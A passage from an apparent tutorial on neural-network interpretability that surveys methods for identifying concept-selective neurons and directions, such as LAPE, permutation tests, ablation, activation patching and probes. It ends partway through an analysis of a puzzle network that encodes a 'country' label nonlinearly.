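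In a follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recommend hit rates and false-alarm rates instead. They look for the cut-off with the largest gap between the two rates. This gap equals the KS distance when the category has the higher values. Even the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both. They conclude that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. This is fair if a detector has to work alone, but a unit can still help recognise a category that it could not identify by itself.

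A high score is also a poor guide to what a unit does. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, removed units from trained networks and found that the class a unit matters most for is rarely the one it is most selective for.

### Language neurons and negative activations

The standard score for finding neurons that specialise in one language is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the entropy of a neuron's activation rates across languages. For each language k, the researcher measures rₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron is positive, and divides it by the sum of these shares over all languages to get a proportion qₖ. The score is −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. With seven languages, it runs from 0, for a neuron that is positive in only one, to ln 7 ≈ 1.95, for a neuron that is positive equally often in all seven.

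A neuron that is positive on 70% of French tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of six other languages has a LAPE score of 1.15. A neuron with rates of 0.7% and 0.05% gets the same score, because the score depends only on the rates' proportions. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which applies LAPE to 21 languages, therefore discards neurons that are not strongly active in any language, then keeps the 1% to 5% with the lowest entropy.

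LAPE treats all negative values alike, but many current language models replace ReLU with a smoother function, often SiLU, which can output small negative values, down to about −0.28. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole distributions of activations instead of activation rates. For each neuron and each pair of languages, the method measures the area shared by the two languages' activation histograms, which is 1 minus their total variation distance. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold (about 0.40 in the language model Llama-3.1-8B), the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the language or languages in the smaller group.

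In a test on seven languages, the new method found 2,972 neurons for single languages in Llama-3.1-8B, including 1,983 that LAPE had missed. English was the only language for which it found more neurons than LAPE, with 188 against 61. Across three models, 63% to 72% of the new method's English neurons had a negative average on English text.

The reason is probably that many of Llama's English neurons are better described as "not English" neurons. They averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages. A neuron that is equally active in six languages and silent in the seventh has an entropy of ln 6 ≈ 1.79, which is close to the maximum, so LAPE would rank it among the least specialised.

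To check whether the neurons matter, the researchers replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Doing this to the English neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.47, so the probability the model gave the correct next token fell to less than a quarter of its former value (geometric mean). Doing the same to LAPE's English neurons raised the loss by only 0.004. Over all seven languages, replacing the new neurons' values worsened prediction of their own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as replacing those of LAPE's neurons.

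The researchers also moved randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the change does not explain the damage. The kind of change also matters, because setting the English neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011, since many of them are already near zero on English text. The difference between the new method and LAPE therefore partly reflects the interventions used. When neurons were set to zero, the new method still did more damage than LAPE in five of the seven languages, but less in Chinese and Japanese.

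The negative neurons also affected the output language differently from the others. To switch the model from English into another language, the researchers patched English neurons together with neurons for the target language. When they used the English neurons whose average on English is negative, 75% of the outputs were in the intended language, compared with 15% for the positive neurons and 1% for LAPE's. When they switched the model into English, at least 96% of the outputs were in English with either the positive neurons or LAPE's, compared with 71% with the negative ones.

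Chinese was an exception. The method found only 27 Chinese neurons in Llama, and patching them had almost no effect. But 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, most often Japanese alone. Patching the Chinese–Japanese neurons raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many written characters, so Chinese alone was the wrong class to use when searching for neurons.

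Replacing the overlap with the KS distance gave almost the same set of neurons. The two scores diverge for components whose distributions differ only in spread, such as the wider component in the table, so most of these language neurons probably differ between languages by a shift. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one histogram has to move to become the other, gave a much less similar set, because it is in the units of the activation and so gives higher scores to neurons with large variance.

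Where the researcher records the values matters more. In these models, the network multiplies each SiLU output by a second number before passing it on. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so LAPE can barely use it to tell languages apart. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead of the SiLU output, LAPE's ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere fell from 22.8 to 4.5, while the new method's fell from 274 to 194.

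### Many tests at once

If none of the 64 components is related to countries, a test at the 5% level will still flag about three of them. The chance of at least one false positive is 96% if the components are independent. In Llama-3.1-8B, testing each of about 458,000 neurons for each of seven languages at the same level would produce about 160,000 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at the 5% level each of the 64 components would need a p-value below 0.0008. This is safe but can be too strict if components are correlated: if all 64 were copies of one another, there would be only one test. A permutation test accounts for this correlation. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes all 64 scores and records the highest. After a thousand shuffles, a real score is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.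 Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so the researcher should shuffle labels by whole document rather than by token where possible.

Two studies of the same kind of model illustrate both corrections. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examines TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave it records from a hospital emergency department and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts were the patients' diagnostic codes. For each of 2,304 neurons and each concept, they computed the mutual information between the two, and then the share p of neurons that scored at least as high for that concept. A neuron's "surprisal" for a concept is −ln p, and its selectivity for that concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts.

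Surprisal depends only on rank, so the best neuron for a concept gets the maximum of ln 2,304 ≈ 7.74 even if it is barely better than noise. Even that neuron cannot reach significance, because the smallest possible p is 1/2,304 and the Bonferroni correction multiplies it by twice the number of neurons times the number of concepts, which always gives more than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

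They reported the best neuron–concept pair for each task, and two of the four were significant. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. The neuron for the "critical outcome" task had the maximum surprisal but a selectivity of 0.30 and a corrected p-value of 1. The researchers concluded that some neurons are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell. They noted that selectivity is measured only against the concepts on the list and tends to be higher when the list is short.

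*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) replaced the ranks with normalised mutual information and the theoretical p-values with permutation tests. Each shuffle reordered the patients the same way for every concept, which kept related diagnoses related, and the tests used the highest score from each shuffle as described above. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective. The best pairs now involved conditions such as heart failure and depressive episodes instead of the malformations and transport accidents of the first study. The second study also used a newer version of TabPFN and left out rare diagnoses, so it is hard to say which change was responsible.

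A correction for multiple tests removes components that pass by chance, but it keeps those with a real but tiny effect. With enough data, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation passes any correction, so effect size needs a separate threshold.

### Control labels

Shuffling the labels shows what a single score would look like by chance. Repeating the whole procedure on a control concept, whose labels are meaningless, shows what results it would produce by chance and whether they would meet the researcher's definition of success.

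Karwa and Singh (2025) used such a control in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*. They had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several linguistic properties. In a negation pair, for example, the second sentence adds "not" to the first. They ran the sentences through three older language models, including BERT, and averaged the final layer over each sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence. BERT's vectors have 768 components.

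Karwa and Singh scored each component by combining three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the signed-rank test (weighted 0.6), mutual information (0.2) and the component's coefficient in a logistic regression that kept only 20 components (0.2). A component with a perfect score, like number 180 for "the" versus "a", is therefore the best on all three measures, but it may not separate the sentences well by itself.

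They then trained classifiers on the top-ranked components, adding one at a time, until accuracy reached 95% of that achieved with all 768 components. In BERT, this took four components for factuality ("is red" versus "could be red"), eight for polarity ("passed" versus "failed"), 19 for intensifiers and 25 for definiteness. So for some of these properties, a few components contain nearly all the information that a linear classifier can use.

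For the control pairs, which were unrelated sentences, a single component was enough to reach the target. But the classifier was right only 52% of the time with all 768 components, so the target, 95% of that accuracy, was 49.4%, below the 50% expected by chance. A better target would be 95% of the full classifier's improvement over chance.

The combined score has a similar weakness. The best control component scored 0.37, compared with 0.99 or more for negation. But Karwa and Singh report that the signed-rank test gave every component an equivalent p-value on the control. If the p-values added nothing to the control scores, the highest possible score was 0.4, and 0.37 was nearly the maximum. The equivalent p-values are also odd, since with random pairs about 38 of 768 should fall below 0.05 by chance. The study did not correct for multiple tests, on the grounds that it used the p-values only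 as weights.

### Correlated concepts and matched inputs

A component can score highly for a concept because it responds to something that usually comes with it, as in the earlier example of capital letters and country names. More data does not help, because the correlation is real. The researcher can compare inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "He flew to Peru in May" and "He flew to Paris in May". Both names have a capital letter and the rest of the sentence is the same, so a component that tracks capital letters or travel does not separate the two sentences.

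Karwa and Singh's pairs differ by small edits, but even a small edit can change several things at once. Adding "not", for example, also makes a sentence longer. Their cross-checks show that the selected components are not specific to one property. The 25 components that ranked highest for intensifiers distinguished "the" from "a" with 84% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for all 768 components. The order of the words in a synonym pair should be arbitrary, yet a few BERT components predicted it correctly about 70% of the time, perhaps because the model that wrote the pairs tended to put the more common word first.

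Matching cannot help if the related concept is missing from the data. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. If their data had not included Danish, those neurons would have looked more specific to Swedish than they are.

### Rare classes

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences name a country. On one component, 400 of the other sentences have higher values than all 100, and the remaining 9,500 have lower values. The AUC is 0.96, because a random country sentence has a higher value than a random other sentence 96% of the time. The average precision is only 0.11, because the 400 sentences with the highest values don't name a country.

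Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for problems of this kind. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random. A measure fails if its score hardly changes, because it then cannot distinguish the right concept from one that is too narrow. For a component that separates the 100 country sentences perfectly, deleting 50 labels lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.9975, because the sentences that lost their labels are only 50 of the 9,950 without one. Average precision falls to about 0.5. A second test adds incorrect labels. AUC and the mean difference each failed at least one of the tests, while average precision, correlation and three other measures passed both.

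AUC does not depend on how common a class is. This makes it a poor way to choose a description for a neuron, because "names a European country" may score as well as "names a country". The same property is convenient when measuring how well a component separates one fixed class.

Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label, so raw values are not comparable between common and rare concepts. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the maximum is 0.08 bits. Normalising the values and balancing the groups both help. For *ConceptTracer*, Knauer and colleagues removed surplus cases from the larger outcome group and dropped every diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases.

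### Untrained networks

In a well-known neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

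Selective components are to be expected in an untrained network. Each one computes a random weighted sum of its inputs, so if country sentences already differ from others in the input, most of these sums will differ too. In the code that spread a country direction over 64 components, a random direction separated the groups about as well as component 17 did. A wide layer contains thousands of random sums, and the best of them can score highly.

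Correcting for multiple tests does not remove these components, because the difference between the groups is real and will recur on new sentences. The remedy is to run the same screening on several copies of the network with fresh random weights and compare the highest scores. If the trained network scores no higher, the separation did not require training, although the network may still use it. If it scores higher, training has strengthened the separation, but perhaps only because the network was learning something else, such as how to detect names of any kind.

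## Removing and editing components that separate a concept

A component can pass every screening step and still not influence the network's answers. To test whether it does, researchers change its value while the network processes an input, let the later layers run as usual, and compare the output with the original. They call this change an intervention.

### Four interventions on one neuron

The common interventions differ only in the value that replaces the component's own:

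- Zero ablation sets the component to zero on every input.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over all inputs.
- Class-average replacement sets it to its average over the other group, so a country sentence gets the average for sentences without a country, and vice versa.
- Activation patching copies the value from another input. The researcher runs "He flew to Peru in May", stores the value of component 17, then runs "He flew to Paris in May" with the stored value in place of the component's own, and checks whether the country answer changes from no to yes.

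The choice matters a lot for the neuron 5 + t from the folded code, whose value is 4 or 6 for country sentences and 2 or 8 for the others. Suppose the rest of the network outputs yes when this value is between 3 and 7, and no otherwise.

| Intervention | New value | Country sentences (normally yes) | Other sentences (normally no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | no | no |
| Mean ablation | 5 | yes | yes |
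| Other group's average | 5 | yes | yes |
| Patching from the other group | 2 or 8 for country sentences, 4 or 6 for others | no | yes |

Both ablations reduce accuracy to 50%, but mean ablation appears harmless when tested only on country sentences, as does zero ablation when tested only on the other sentences. Only patching reverses the answers for both groups. Class-average replacement should do so too, but the answer for country sentences stays yes because the two groups have the same average.

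This neuron never takes the value 0 or 5 on a real sentence. The later layers weren't trained on such values, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to countries. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) warn in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically. In their image networks, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average values, perhaps because a ReLU often outputs exactly zero.

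If zero ablation changes the answer, the later layers depend on the component being something other than zero. They may depend only on its constant contribution, which has nothing to do with countries. Mean ablation keeps that contribution, so if it changes the answer, the component's variation matters, though that variation may still concern something other than countries. If class-average replacement changes an answer that mean ablation doesn't, it ties the answer more specifically to the difference between the two groups' averages. A successful patch shows that the difference between two particular inputs in this component alone is enough to change the answer. If the inputs differ in more than the concept, any of those differences could be responsible.

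A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. After an ablation, other components may supply the same information. Replacing a component's value with a class average can miss an effect if the network uses the spread of the values instead of their average. The other components may also outweigh a patched one.

A researcher should also check for side effects by recording the example classifier's answers to all eight questions after each intervention. If removing component 17 harms every answer equally, the component probably carries something general, such as the length of the sentence.

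### Redundant components

In the code that spreads one country direction over 64 components, a next layer that adds them up and outputs yes when the sum is above 16 would be right 97.7% of the time. Fixing component 17 at its average lowers this to 97.6%. Patching component 17 from a country sentence into another sentence changes fewer than 1% of answers, while patching all 64 components reproduces the country sentence's answer exactly. Both tests on component 17 alone show almost no effect, even though the network uses it as much as any other component.

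Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for an answer. Patching its activation into an input that lacks the concept tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two neurons are exact copies of each other. If the network answers yes when either is active, each is sufficient but not necessary. If it answers yes only when both are active, each is necessary but not sufficient. The results of ablation and patching depend on how later layers combine the neurons, even though the neurons' activation histograms are the same in both cases.

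Redundancy can also differ between concepts. In one test in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, which examined small image classifiers, removing random groups of units harmed recognition of the digit 7 most and the digit 3 least, perhaps because the network stored the 3 more redundantly. The two digits were equally easy to separate in the data. The researchers conclude that neither a unit's selectivity nor the effect of removing it is enough to establish its importance.

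### The dispute over class-selective units

Morcos and colleagues compared how selective each unit in an image network is with how much damage its removal does, which started a long argument. They measured selectivity as class-mean selectivity, (μ₁ − μ₀)/(μ₁ + μ₀), and removed units by zeroing them one at a time. In convolutional networks, they treated a whole feature map, the responses of one filter across the image, as a unit.

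In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Measuring selectivity with mutual information gave similar results. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them could be misleading.

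Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a small change in overall accuracy can include large losses in particular classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Averaged over 365 classes, a loss of that size in one class comes to only 0.14 points.

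The largest of 365 changes will be sizeable partly by chance, so the experiment needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and removed the resulting directions instead of units. Removing units did more damage to individual classes than removing random directions, which is decent evidence that the network concentrates class information in units.

Selectivity was still an imperfect predictor of this damage. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a 2018 review, reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a unit's selectivity which class its removal would harm most, and it was right for 38% of units in new networks. That is far above chance with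 365 classes, but it was wrong for most units, which fits Martin's finding.

Removing several units at once gives a better idea of how much a class depends on them. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Similarly, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

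All these experiments removed units after training, so they could not show whether a network needs to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed selectivity during training. They subtracted α times the average selectivity from the usual loss, so a negative α discouraged selective units and a positive α encouraged them.

Discouraging selectivity in ResNet18, an image network trained on 200 categories, reduced its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the intervention. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and 95% with a drop of about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, which fell to about 25% in ResNet18 at a strong setting.

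A network could satisfy this training objective with little loss of class information by moving that information onto directions that mix several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective, although hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. A network could also lower its measured selectivity by adding a constant to every unit. Adding 10 to averages of 3 and 1 reduces selectivity from 0.5 to 0.08 without changing the separation. A comparison that ignores constants and rotations showed that the layers had changed in other ways, so added constants are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison does not show how much separation remained.

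These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that can work without selective units when training discourages them may still rely on them when training does not.

The importance of selective units can also change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, as it learned to classify photographs. Selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell. Suppressing it from the start impaired learning, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the trained network, removing selective units from these layers did less harm than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more harm. Some selective units may therefore be left over from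 a stage when the network relied on them more.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model tracks sentiment, though nobody had trained the network to recognise it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, which for English is usually the next character. They then trained a logistic regression to classify reviews as positive or negative from the network's final state, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others.

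On IMDB film reviews, a histogram of this unit's values had two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A threshold between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that almost all the sentiment information the model retained was in a single number.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote. At 1 the model produced positive reviews, and at −1 it produced negative ones, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences. They thought this might come from a bias in the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence is a set of sample reviews without a measured success rate, but it suggests that the unit influences what the model writes.

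In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether the classifier needed the unit. They retrained the classifier with the unit deleted from its inputs, and again with the unit as its only input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four collections of reviews.

| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
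|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered the score by at most 0.7 points, so the other units held nearly all the information the classifier needed. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 random units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron could still be unusual, because each of these classifiers used 100 units, but the result shows that a lot of information about sentiment lay outside it.

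This corrects the claim that sentiment was in a single number, but it doesn't affect the steering result, because Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model. The unit was nearly enough on its own for a classifier to read sentiment, though the classifier could also do so without it, and fixing the unit's value could influence the text the model wrote. Neither experiment showed whether the model needed the unit to write a negative review.

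They also found that the final state depended heavily on the last words of a review. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence cut the full classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. The final state therefore seems to reflect the sentiment of recent text more than that of the whole review.

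Research on later language models has mostly looked for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment feature across a range of models and tasks, with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. Intervening along that direction changed the models' behaviour, which is causal evidence that they represent sentiment linearly, even where no single neuron stands out.

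### Neurons that a probe ranks highly

A probe can use information that the network ignores, so its weights may not show which neurons matter. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the 768 components of a multilingual version of BERT for grammatical properties such as number and tense. The first ranked components by their weights in a linear probe. The second assumed bell-shaped distributions and repeatedly added whichever component most improved a classifier built on that assumption. The third used no probe and ranked components by how much their averages differed between values of the property.

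Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by training a probe on the top-ranked components, so the result depends on the probe as well as the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing each probe with every ranking, including reversed and random ones, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. Only about half showed the expected pattern, in which every original ranking did better than a random one and every reversed ranking did worse. In many of the others, one probe did better with a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but it was also better at learning random labels attached to words, a sign that it was partly memorising them.

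They then modified the highest-ranked components and measured how BERT's word predictions changed with respect to the property. Modifying the components with the largest differences in averages affected the predictions more than modifying those chosen by either probe, even though the former were not the best inputs for a probe. The components that encoded a property overlapped only partly with those that BERT used for it.

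The earlier example of shared noise suggests one reason. If h₂ contains the same noise as h₁ plus a country signal, a probe gives the two components equal and opposite weights to cancel the noise. Ranking components by the size of their weights then puts h₁ level with h₂, although h₁ alone carries no information about countries. If the network never performs that subtraction, editing h₁ will not change its answer about the country. A simple comparison of averages would not select h₁.

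### Personality neurons in a language model

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured the difference between influencing a probe and influencing a language model's output. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each one concerned. For each trait, they ranked the neurons in the MLP layers by average precision and selected the top 30%.

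To move a statement from its true trait to a target trait, the researchers raised the target's neurons to near the top of their range and lowered the true trait's neurons to near the bottom. Doing this in layer 16 changed a linear probe's prediction to the target in more than 80% of trials for some traits. Raising the target's neurons alone also worked, with few changes to any other trait. Lowering the true trait's neurons alone mostly spread the probe's predictions across the remaining traits.

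The effect on the model's own answer was much weaker. Editing layer 16 alone almost never changed the answer to the target. Changing it required editing the selected neurons throughout the model, and even then the best results were around 50%. Extraversion was the easiest target, while attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead. Edits targeting conscientiousness or open-mindedness had little effect.

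The probe's score was easier to change than the model's answer, as we would expect. These neurons add their output to the vector that the probe reads, and the score is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. The model's answer also depends on all the later layers, where other components can counteract the edit. A change in the probe's score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has changed the model's behaviour.

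The test of behaviour was also narrow, because the model only had to pick one label from a list to say which trait a statement described. It did not test free text or how the model itself would act. Harada and Hamada chose the neurons using the same 60 statements on which they tested the edits, so the results may not carry over fully to new statements. In a model of this size, 30% of the neurons is well over 100,000. Editing equally many random neurons by similar amounts, as in the language-neuron study, would help to show how much of the effect came from the chosen neurons' selectivity.

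### Patching that opens a dormant pathway

Activation patching can also target a direction instead of a single component. The researcher moves the activation vector along the direction until its weighted sum matches another input's, and leaves everything perpendicular unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not use the direction.

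Even a network with three hidden neurons can produce this illusion. Suppose that for an input x, the neurons have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and all of it comes from h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

An input of 1 gives the vector (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the sum h₁ + h₂ from the second input into the first raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each of the two neurons. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Of these two neurons, only h₁ differs between the inputs and only h₂ affects the output, and no real input ever connects them. The patch still makes their sum appear to carry the input to the output.

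Patching h₁ and h₂ as whole neurons copies the values 5 and 0 and leaves the output at 1. Single-component patching cannot produce this illusion, because a dormant neuron has the same value on both inputs. But such patching can still combine values that never otherwise occur together.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest. If the effect is similar, that is evidence against an illusion. In the example, only h₂ remains, and patching it does nothing. The second check is to compare how much the two parts of the direction vary across real inputs, since an illusion needs one part that varies and another that hardly varies.

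The same thing can happen in a trained language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a case in which the model had to predict which of two people a sentence would name next. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which should have transferred everything the direction carried, increased that preference by 8%. Checking only the size of the edit would not catch such a case, because a patch along one direction never moves the vector further than patching the whole layer does.

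Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Part of the disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to establish. A pathway that the tested inputs never activate cannot help explain how the network produced its answers on those inputs, but it is a real part of what the network can do when someone edits its activations. Dormancy also depends on the inputs chosen, and h₂ might be active on a kind of sentence the researcher did not include.

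## A network with one feature known to be stored nonlinearly

Disputes about removing and patching neurons are hard to settle when nobody knows how the network stores the concept. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) uses a network for which part of the answer is public. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small text classifier and announced that one of its layers represents seven labels linearly and an eighth in some other way. Contestants had to identify the nonlinear label, describe the geometry the network uses for it, and train their own network with a stranger representation.

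The classifier is much like the one in the running example. A fixed, pretrained sentence encoder turns a text into 384 numbers, and five trained layers turn these into eight yes-or-no answers. Six show whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. The other two show whether it is a question and what its sentiment is. The network gets each label right more than 95% of the time. The puzzle is about a layer with 64 components. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature on a …*, a contestant's write-up that received an honourable mention, places this layer at the output of the third ReLU. Other contestants call it "hidden 2" because they count from zero.

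BlueDot lists about 150 correct submissions, but its announcement doesn't include a solution. The figures below come from posts that contestants wrote on the forum LessWrong. The posts were not peer-reviewed. Three of them analyse the original network in detail. They use different probes and describe the code differently, but their measurements mostly agree.

### The label that linear probes miss

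The table compares linear and nonlinear probes for country, the feature known to be stored nonlinearly, in the three analyses. The last row is on a different scale because that analysis uses AUC, while the other two use accuracy.

| Measure | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with one linear layer trained for all eight labels | 44.5% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy, with a separate logistic regression per label | 43% | 96% |
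| AUC | 0.487 | 0.987 |

For the other seven labels, linear probes reached an accuracy of at least 97% or an AUC of at least 0.995. The failure on country is also specific to this layer. Separate logistic regressions classified country with 99% accuracy one layer earlier and 96% one layer later.

A flexible probe can sometimes work out a label that the network itself never computes, so a nonlinear probe's success doesn't always show that the network computes the label. But this network answers the country question correctly 96.4% of the time, and its later layers receive only these 64 numbers. The layer must therefore contain the information, and the only open question is how the information is stored.

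The two linear accuracies are oddly low, since guessing would give about 50%. One possible reason is that the two groups have almost the same average over the whole data set. If country sentences in the training part have a slightly higher average than the other group on some component, those in the test part must have a slightly lower one. The probe then learns a small weight from the training sentences that points the wrong way on the test sentences.

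When a logistic probe learns nothing useful from the whole layer, the theorem on equal averages implies that the groups have practically equal averages on every component. Ranking the 64 neurons by the difference in averages would therefore not identify any useful for country. If a neuron's histograms differ between groups, they must differ in spread or shape.

### 53 silent neurons

One solver also looked at the layer's values before the ReLU, where 53 of the 64 neurons were negative for nearly every sentence. A linear probe on those 53 neurons identified country with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a linear probe on the other 11. The ReLU then sets the 53 negative values to zero, which removes the linear copy of country.

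Whether a search finds country neurons therefore depends on where the researcher records the values. Before the ReLU, some of the 53 neurons must have different averages for sentences that name a country and sentences that don't, or a linear probe could not read country from them. If the differences were large enough, these neurons would pass a test corrected for multiple comparisons and hold up on new sentences. But the network could not use them, because the next layer receives zero from them whether or not the sentence names a country. Ablating them by setting their outputs to zero would change almost nothing.

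The layer has 64 components on paper, but after the ReLU only about 11 of them vary to any extent.

The same solver also trained a small nonlinear probe with a penalty for every neuron it used, a simple form of sparse probing. Seven neurons were enough to identify country with 96.3% accuracy (±0.5 points), compared with 96.7% for all 64. Only 11 of the 64 neurons carry any information, so the probe's use of seven is little evidence of a compact group of country neurons.

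The sparse probe also didn't explain how these seven neurons encode the label. It showed that together they contain the label, but a nonlinear probe is itself a small network, and seven dimensions are too many to plot. So the solver had to look for directions that combine the neurons.

### Two ways to find the shape

People often start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. For this layer, plotting the activations along those directions gave a shapeless cloud. PCA doesn't use the labels, and the other seven features also make the activations vary, so the directions with the most spread may not be the ones that matter for country.

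The solver then used a bottleneck probe, which learns the projection and the classifier together. It first computes

z = Ph

where h is the list of 64 activations and P is a table of weights with k rows, so z has only k numbers. A small nonlinear network then has to predict country from z alone. Training adjusts P as well as the small network, so the probe looks for the k directions that are most useful for country. If accuracy stays high when k is 1 or 2, the researcher can plot z and see the code.

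The probe reached 97.3% with k = 2, slightly better than the nonlinear probe on all 64 neurons, and still reached 94.7% with k = 1.

The two learned directions were 61 degrees apart and had different lengths, so plotting with them would distort distances and squash a circle into an ellipse. The solver replaced them with two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the same plane. In the corrected plot, distance from the centre encodes country. The country sentences form four small clusters around the centre, and the other sentences lie further out. The angle around the centre depends on food and sentiment. A classifier given only the angle identified food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

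Another solver took a different route, through a quadratic probe. This is a logistic regression that receives the squares and pairwise products of its inputs as well as the inputs themselves. Its score has the form

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

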